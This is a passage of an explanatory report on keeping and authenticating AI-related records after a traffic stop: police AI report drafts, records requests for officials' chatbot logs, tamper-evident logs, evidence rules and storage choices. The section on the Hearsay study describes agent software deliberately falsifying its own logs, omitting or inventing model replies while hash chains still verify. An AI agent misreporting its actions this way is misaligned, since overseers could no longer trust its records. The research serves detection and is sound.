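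SB 524 also doesn't say who can see the first draft, and it sets no penalty for a department that fails to keep one. If the driver faces a charge in California, her lawyer can ask for the draft along with the other evidence. If she only wants to complain, the department may try to withhold it as an investigative record, as it could with the video. The law says that an AI draft isn't the officer's statement, which is fair to an officer who didn't write it but makes it harder to argue that the officer changed their account.

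Another Utah bill, the Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would as introduced have required each department to publish its AI policy and say which safeguards it used, including minimum edits and deliberate errors. It wouldn't have required departments to keep drafts. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records a 28–0 Senate vote in February, but the House returned the bill in March without passing it.

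Elsewhere, police can often use these tools without any specific rule about drafts. SmarterArticles, citing Cowboy State Daily, reports that three Wyoming departments were testing AI for reports or evidence in August 2026, and that no state law required them to keep the original draft or disclose the AI's role.

Some prosecutors have also set limits. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it wouldn't accept narratives written with AI. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported in November on an email about disclosing AI use that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, sent to police agencies. Police have a strong reason to comply, because they need prosecutors to take their cases. But a prosecutor may never see the report of a stop that leads to no charge, even if the driver has a serious complaint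 about the stop.

### Requests for officials' own chats

Public-records laws can cover officials' conversations with chatbots too. In March 2025 *New Scientist* published ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, after obtaining them under the Freedom of Information Act. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. His department refused the magazine's first request because his history mixed personal and official chats. It released the official ones after the magazine narrowed the request.

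Later that year, the reporter Nate Sanford obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham in Washington State. His reporting for the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX showed that officials used ChatGPT to draft policy documents, mayors' letters and replies to residents, who usually didn't know it had been used. Sanford later reported on a prompt in which a Bellingham employee asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would exclude a particular software company, a purpose the finished contract documents wouldn't have revealed.

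Agencies can refuse such requests on several grounds. A UK department can withhold information about policy it is still developing, or reject a request that would take too much staff time. Many US laws protect drafts and internal advice, and an agency could argue that a chat is both. Police can also cite exemptions for investigations.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A benefits officer may have pasted a claimant's medical history into the chat, which the agency would have to remove before releasing it. Officials may also stop asking basic questions if they expect newspapers to print them, and it's better for a minister to ask what a term means than to pretend to know. Those reasons are much weaker when an official asks how to describe an encounter with someone who has complained about it.

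As with the Chicago officers' emails, a chat in a personal account may still be obtainable. In 2015, Washington's Supreme Court ruled in *Nissen v. Pierce County* that a prosecutor's work-related text messages were public records even though they were on his own phone. But the court left the search to the employee, who has to hand over the relevant messages and swear that the search was adequate. So the officer in the driver's case would decide, at least at first, which chats counted as work.

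A records request can also stop an agency from destroying a record. Under Washington's public-records law, if someone requests a record that is due for destruction, the agency must keep it until it resolves the request. In Britain, it is a crime to destroy requested information to prevent its release. Anyone can make a public-records request, unlike a preservation request to OpenAI.

If the stop happened in Washington, the driver could write to the department the next morning and ask for the officer's chats about it, any AI draft of the report, and the log of who requested the draft. The department might refuse to release them while it investigated, but it would have to keep them in the meantime. She should name ChatGPT as well as Draft One in her request, because a search of Axon's system wouldn't find chats in the officer's personal ChatGPT account.

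## Logs that users keep themselves and their weight in court

A public-records request covers only what an agency has, and the agency does the searching. If the driver kept her own log, she wouldn't need the department or OpenAI to find it. But the city's lawyers could argue that she had months to edit it. She would have to preserve the log until she needed it and convince people with no reason to trust her that she hadn't altered it.

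### The "Right to History"

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for logs that users keep themselves. Privacy law already gives many people access to the data that companies hold about them. Zhang argues that they should also have a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do for them on their own hardware. The paper comes with PunkGo, a working program that keeps this record.

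The agent reports each action to PunkGo, which checks that the user has allowed that kind of action on that file or service. PunkGo then deducts the action from a budget, writes an entry in the log and returns a numbered receipt. The budget, which Zhang calls energy, stops a faulty agent from flooding the computer with requests. Users can also require their own approval for certain actions, and PunkGo logs both the approval request and the user's answer.

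Zhang sets out five guarantees and tested each one.

| Guarantee | What it means | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | PunkGo adds entries but never changes or removes them | Zhang altered a stored entry directly, and verification failed, as it should |
| Completeness | Every permitted action within the budget gets an entry | All 15 permitted actions had entries |
| Integrity | One short code matches the exact contents of the whole log | Separate software confirmed all 10 entries |
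| Boundary enforcement | PunkGo accepts no action outside the agent's permissions | It gave the right answer in all 7 scenarios |
| Energy conservation | No agent can overspend its budget | It refused the first action that would have done so |

PunkGo adds little delay. On a fast desktop computer, it typically took 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and could handle about 400 actions a second. But it slows down as the log grows, and Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000 entries. Someone whose agents took 1,000 actions a day would pass that number in a little over three months, well before the deadline for most lawsuits. The slowdown looks fixable, since *Soei* (2026) describes a different tamper-evident log that stored 42,398 events from five months of one software developer's agent activity in 15 megabytes and took a third of a second to verify.

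The guarantee of completeness doesn't cover everything an agent does or attempts. PunkGo doesn't confine the agent, so a command that the agent ran without reporting would leave no entry. Attempts that PunkGo blocks leave no entry either, which Zhang presents as a deliberate trade-off. When an agent reports a command, PunkGo stores codes that identify the input and output but doesn't check that the files behind those codes exist. A user who lost the files could prove that something happened but not what it was.

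PunkGo protects the log from the agent but not from the computer's owner, which is its most serious limit in a court case. The driver has full control of her computer, and Zhang acknowledges that someone with such control can stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the log.

She also wouldn't have had much to record. Her agent filed the complaint from OpenAI's cloud browser, where PunkGo can't run, and the officer's words reached ChatGPT through her phone.

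### A chain of three entries

A tamper-evident log is built so that anyone checking it can detect later changes. Most designs use a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it.

Suppose the driver's phone had kept a three-entry log of the stop. The hashes here are made up and much shorter than real ones.

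| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer asks for her licence | None | 4c |
| 2 | Officer gives an order twice | 4c | 9e |
| 3 | Officer returns the licence | 9e | 27 |

If she changes "twice" to "once", the hash of entry 2 becomes, say, b3. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, 9e, so anyone who checks the chain will see that it is broken. But she can put b3 into entry 3 and recalculate that entry's hash, which might now be 61. The chain is valid again, and nothing in it shows that she changed it.

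The remedy is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash held by someone else. If she had sent the hash 27 to a friend on the evening of the stop, the friend could show that a log ending in 61 is not the one she had that night. A public timestamping service can also provide a checkpoint by signing the hash together with the time, without receiving the log.

A checkpoint also guards against a simpler trick, deleting the end of the log. If she deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that after someone has taken over a machine, detecting that the end of a log is missing requires copies kept elsewhere.

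The date of the checkpoint could help the driver more than the mathematics could. She learned on November 24 that the number of orders mattered, so a checkpoint from September 8 would show that she hadn't changed the log to answer the department's letter.

PunkGo uses a variation called a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, then pairs the results, until one hash is left. This lets a user prove that a single entry belongs to the log without revealing the others. For a log of 10,000 entries, the proof needs 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes in total, because 14 rounds of pairing can cover up to 16,384 entries. The driver could show a police oversight body the entry about the order and withhold what the log says about the two beers. In a lawsuit, however, the city could still demand the rest of the log.

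A digital signature can't replace a checkpoint when the user holds the signing key. *NovaFabric* (2026) acknowledges that anyone with the key to its own signed records can produce a valid one. Zhang suggests running PunkGo in a protected part of the processor that even the computer's owner can't alter. This would make rebuilding the log much harder, but it is future work.

Someone other than the owner might also tamper with the log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular agents that run on users' own machines. In all four, the code that controls access to files had the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. A malicious email or add-on that hijacked such an agent might therefore reach its log.

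### Unaltered, complete and true

A checkpoint supports the claim that nobody has changed a log since a certain time, but it doesn't show that the log is complete or that its contents are true.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated the difference with coding agents. They made one agent's software falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out the AI model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The log's hash chain passed verification all 28 times because the software wrote the falsehoods before calculating the hashes.

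Logs can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the software rejected the message and logged neither the message nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs were missing rejected messages, though all 19 looked orderly. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

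Reading a log carefully often doesn't reveal that it has been altered. Researchers altered 115 logs in one place each and asked three AI models and a panel of people to spot the changes. The model that best told altered logs from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered logs, and the human panel flagged 37%.

A second record worked far better. The researchers placed separate software between the agent and the AI model to log everything that passed, then compared the two logs. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The AI company's copies of 708 exchanges also matched the second record exactly. These were short coding tasks in a controlled setting, so the method might do worse on a messy log of phone calls and web pages.

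Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a second record is necessary. Suppose a company says that a person approved every email its agent sent. The agent sends three emails, the last without approval, and leaves that one out of its log. The log is then identical to that of an honest agent that sent only the two approved emails, so nobody can conclude from the log alone that the company's claim is true. A record from the company's mail server, which the agent doesn't write, would show the extra email.

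Disproving such a claim is easier, because it takes only one authentic email and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it. Zhao therefore allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable.

The driver says the officer gave only one order. Her transcript can prove that only if it is complete, and her phone's microphone could have missed a second order. The department could contradict her with a single authentic recording of that order. To support her account, she would also want the body-camera audio, because she didn't make it and it might have caught what her phone missed.

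Zhao's standard is stricter than a court's. It requires evidence that rules out every other possibility, whereas a civil jury decides what is more likely than not. In the driver's criminal case, the prosecution has to prove its version beyond reasonable doubt, so even an incomplete log might help her.

A log can be unaltered and complete and still be wrong. It might faithfully preserve ChatGPT's transcription of "stay put" as "step out".

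### Getting the log into evidence

US courts require much less than a hash chain before letting a jury see a record. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the driver needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what she says it is. She could testify that she was using ChatGPT during the stop, that she saved the file that night and that it matches what she heard. The city could still argue that she edited the file, and the jury would decide how much weight to give the log.

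Two rules added in 2017 can let her establish this point without calling a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as the times of an agent's tool calls, if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which an expert usually certifies by comparing hashes. Under either rule, she has to give the city notice and a chance to inspect the material.

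OpenAI could easily certify its own logs under Rule 902(13), but the driver probably couldn't certify PunkGo's herself, so she would have to pay an expert to do it. Neither certificate would establish that the log was complete, or that the officer said what the transcript contains.

The other obstacle is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it unless an exception applies. Only people can make statements under the federal rule, so data that a machine generates by itself usually isn't hearsay. In 2015, for example, a federal appeals court held that coordinates placed automatically on a Google Earth image weren't hearsay.

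Different parts of the driver's log would therefore get different treatment.

| Part of the log | Who offers it | Is hearsay likely to keep it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic timestamps and tool results | Either side | No |
| The officer's order on the audio | The driver | No, because she is proving that the officer gave it, not that it was true |
| Her remark to ChatGPT that evening that there was only one order | The driver | Probably, unless an exception applies |
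| Her question about the two beers | The city or the prosecution | No, because it is an opposing party's own statement |

As the last two rows show, her opponents can use almost anything she typed to an assistant, but she usually can't use her own words to prove her version of events. An exception covers descriptions that people give during an event or immediately afterwards, so a remark she made as the officer walked away would have a better chance of being admitted than one she typed at home.

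These are federal rules. Many states have similar ones, but her criminal charge would follow the state's version.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

No federal rule of evidence deals specifically with AI. Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a person would count as expert testimony. The evidence would then have to pass the reliability test that judges apply to expert testimony.

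The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules approved the draft for public comment in May 2025. By the following spring, it had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn. The rule is more than three years from taking effect even if the committee revives it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

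The American Bar Association opposed Rule 707 because it thought the existing rules on experts were enough. Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She suggested that the rule should cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead of "machine-generated evidence". Her wording would suit AI logs better because it would clearly cover an assistant's judgement that the officer sounded aggressive, but not the plain audio.

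The committee has also discussed deepfakes (convincing AI fakes) at several meetings. The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft under which the city would first have to offer some evidence that AI had fabricated the driver's recording. She would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 now sets. U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments Published for Public Comment* lists neither this draft nor Rule 707 among the evidence rules for 2026. The driver would face the ordinary standard, but a checkpoint from the night of the stop would still be a good answer to a claim that the recording was fake.

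### Audio, transcripts and summaries

Hashing a transcript protects its text from later changes but can't correct a word the software transcribed incorrectly, and a summary made from the transcript may repeat the mistake.

In 2023 Anjalie Field and colleagues tested speech recognition on police body camera audio from traffic stops. After training on similar recordings, the software got about 12% to 13% of officers' words wrong, and 44% to 49% of the words spoken by the people they stopped. The microphone was on the officer's chest, which probably explains part of the gap. On the driver's phone, the officer would be the distant speaker. Current software is probably more accurate.

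The software can also add phrases or whole sentences that nobody said. Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that this happened in about 1% of the clips they ran through OpenAI's Whisper, and more often when speakers paused for longer. A roadside stop has long silences while the officer checks a licence, and one invented sentence would be enough to add a second order to the transcript.

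US law also favours the recording. Under Rule 1002, a party who wants to prove what a recording contains normally has to produce it. Rule 1004 allows other evidence of the contents if the recording is lost, unless the party offering that evidence lost or destroyed the recording in bad faith. OpenAI deleted the driver's audio on its own schedule, so she could argue that this exception covered a transcript she had exported, but the city would answer that she had deleted the chat herself.

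If she can keep only one thing, it should be the audio. She can make a new transcript from it later, with better software or a human typist, but nobody can recover the audio from a transcript.

### eyeWitness to Atrocities

Someone with no stake in the dispute can provide much of the trust that a user's own log lacks. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares this to an aircraft's flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens after a crash, so nobody has to rely on the crew's word. A log on the user's own machine is more like a logbook the crew writes.

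Phone video already has something close to a flight recorder. eyeWitness to Atrocities, an organisation the International Bar Association set up in London, launched an app in 2015 for people documenting war crimes. The app saves each photo, video or sound recording with the time, the location and details of nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi networks, and calculates a hash. Users can't edit a recording in the app or import one from elsewhere.

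The user then sends the file to eyeWitness, which keeps the original on secure servers and logs everyone who handles it. Its staff can later confirm to a court that the file matches what the phone captured. Users don't have to give their names, and they can keep a copy to publish.

In September 2018 a military court in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity over attacks on villages in 2012. It was the first trial to use material from the eyeWitness app, which investigators had used to photograph traces of the attacks, such as graves, years later. The app could help show when and where the photographs were taken, but the court needed other evidence to connect the commanders to the killings.

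An app like this would let the driver answer the accusation that she had edited her recording. It wouldn't show that the recording was complete, because the person holding the phone chooses when to start and stop. eyeWitness itself wouldn't take her case, since it collects evidence of international crimes. The nearest American equivalent for ordinary police encounters was the ACLU's Mobile Justice app, which no longer exists. A police oversight body or a legal charity could run a new one, but it would need steady funding, because the evidence may be lost if its custodian closes after three years.

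### Encrypted recordings that open on agreed terms

A custodian that can read a recording can also leak it or hand it to the police. One way to avoid this is to encrypt the recording on the user's phone and let people open it only under terms they agreed to beforehand. Two proposals each cover part of this arrangement.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the outside services that an agent uses sign receipts for what they receive. A service encrypts each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then posts it to a public log. The owner can't forge a receipt because she doesn't have the service's signing key. If the police department's website worked this way, the department couldn't plausibly deny receiving the driver's complaint. But the department has little reason to offer such receipts unless a law requires them. An owner who loses her decryption key also can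 no longer read her receipts.

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes an AI auditor that examines all of one organisation's confidential records to answer questions it has agreed with another organisation. Both receive the answers, and then the auditor's copy of the records is erased. The driver and the city could agree to ask only how many orders the officer gave, and nobody would learn about the beers or what the passenger said. Forethought thinks the most useful versions would need very high reliability and may be technically difficult. The city would probably also insist on hearing the audio itself. A retired judge whom both sides trusted could do the same job today for a fee.

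A user can split the encryption key among several people. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret so that, for example, any two of three people can recover it. Suppose the key is the number 7. The driver draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 3 at each step, so the next three points are 10, 13 and 16. She keeps the first of these, gives the second to her lawyer and the third to a legal charity. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point doesn't, because many lines pass through it. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

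This method controls how many people must agree to open the recording, but not their reasons for opening it. The lawyer and the charity could open it together without asking the driver, and a court could order them to. Any limits on when they may open it would have to be in a contract, which might let the charity use its share only if she asked, died or was in custody. She should also choose a charity that would challenge a subpoena.

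### Four places to keep a log

The choice depends on what the user fears most. The table compares four arrangements for a recording like the driver's.

| Risk | AI provider | User's own device | Encrypted backup that the provider can't read | Independent custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | The provider's deletion schedule applies | One broken phone can destroy it | It survives a broken phone but not a lost key | It survives both, if the custodian does |
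| Seizure | Police can take a warrant to the company | Police can take the device | Police get data they can't read | Police or litigants can go to the custodian |
| Compelled unlocking | The company can open it without the user | A court may order the user to unlock it | The same, if anyone knows the backup exists | The custodian may have to open it, unless it lacks the key |
| Claims of forgery | Hard to sustain, because the company has no stake | Easy to make without an outside checkpoint | Weaker if the upload date is early | Weakest if the custodian's app made the recording |
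| Bystander privacy | The company can read everything | Nobody else has a copy | The company can't read it | Staff may hear everyone |

Providers' logs hold up well against claims of forgery because users can't easily change them. They do badly on nearly every other measure, and some proposals would remove even that advantage. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that AI services separate chats from users' identities so thoroughly that an identifiable record couldn't exist. Police would then have less to demand, but the provider also couldn't confirm that a conversation was the driver's.

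Schneier (2025) argues in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* that people should keep their personal data in a store they control, separate from the AI systems that draw on it. A user would then have the authoritative copy of her own history. This would help with loss of access, but it would also make her the obvious person to search or subpoena.

Police can seize a phone more easily than they can search it, and American courts disagree about whether they can make the owner unlock it. The Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to testify against themselves, but generally not from having to hand over documents they wrote voluntarily. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2019 that a suspect didn't have to reveal a password, but New Jersey's held in 2020 that one did. Federal appeals courts reached different results on fingerprints in 2024 and 2025, in cases with somewhat different facts.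 A passcode is therefore probably safer than a fingerprint. In Britain, refusing a lawful demand for a key is a crime.

If the driver sues, a judge can also order her to decrypt the relevant recording for the city.

Bystanders' privacy is best protected when the fewest people can open the recording. Zhang suggests that a log kept for personal use falls outside most data-protection law because the user is recording only herself. That reasoning doesn't apply to the driver, whose log includes her passenger and the officer. Even a log with no bystanders can expose secrets. *Soei* reports that 16 of the developer's 45 agent sessions contained text that looked like passwords or access keys, often because the agents had repeated it in their own messages. The project's log removed such text before saving.

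Deletion is harder in a log that never removes entries. Zhang and *Agent Flight Recorder* both propose encrypting the entries, then destroying the keys when someone has a right to erasure. The chain still verifies because the hashes cover the encrypted text. If the passenger asked, the driver could erase the back-seat conversation without breaking the rest of the log, provided she had encrypted that part separately and no dispute required her to keep it.

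An encrypted backup is probably the best choice for a traffic stop, because it survives the loss of a phone without exposing the passenger's data to anyone new. Its main weaknesses are that the passenger could lose the key or be accused of forging the log. Dividing the key among three people would deal with the first problem, and a timestamped hash would deal with much of the second. Someone planning to document an armed group would be better off using an independent custodian, because their own phone is likely to be searched and a foreign court may need a witness who can explain the file.

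The driver could already do a version of this by recording the audio on her phone, saving it that night to an encrypted backup, and getting a free timestamp for its hash. On November 24 she could have played the recording and counted the orders herself. If she heard two, she would still have to keep the recording, and the city could ask for it.
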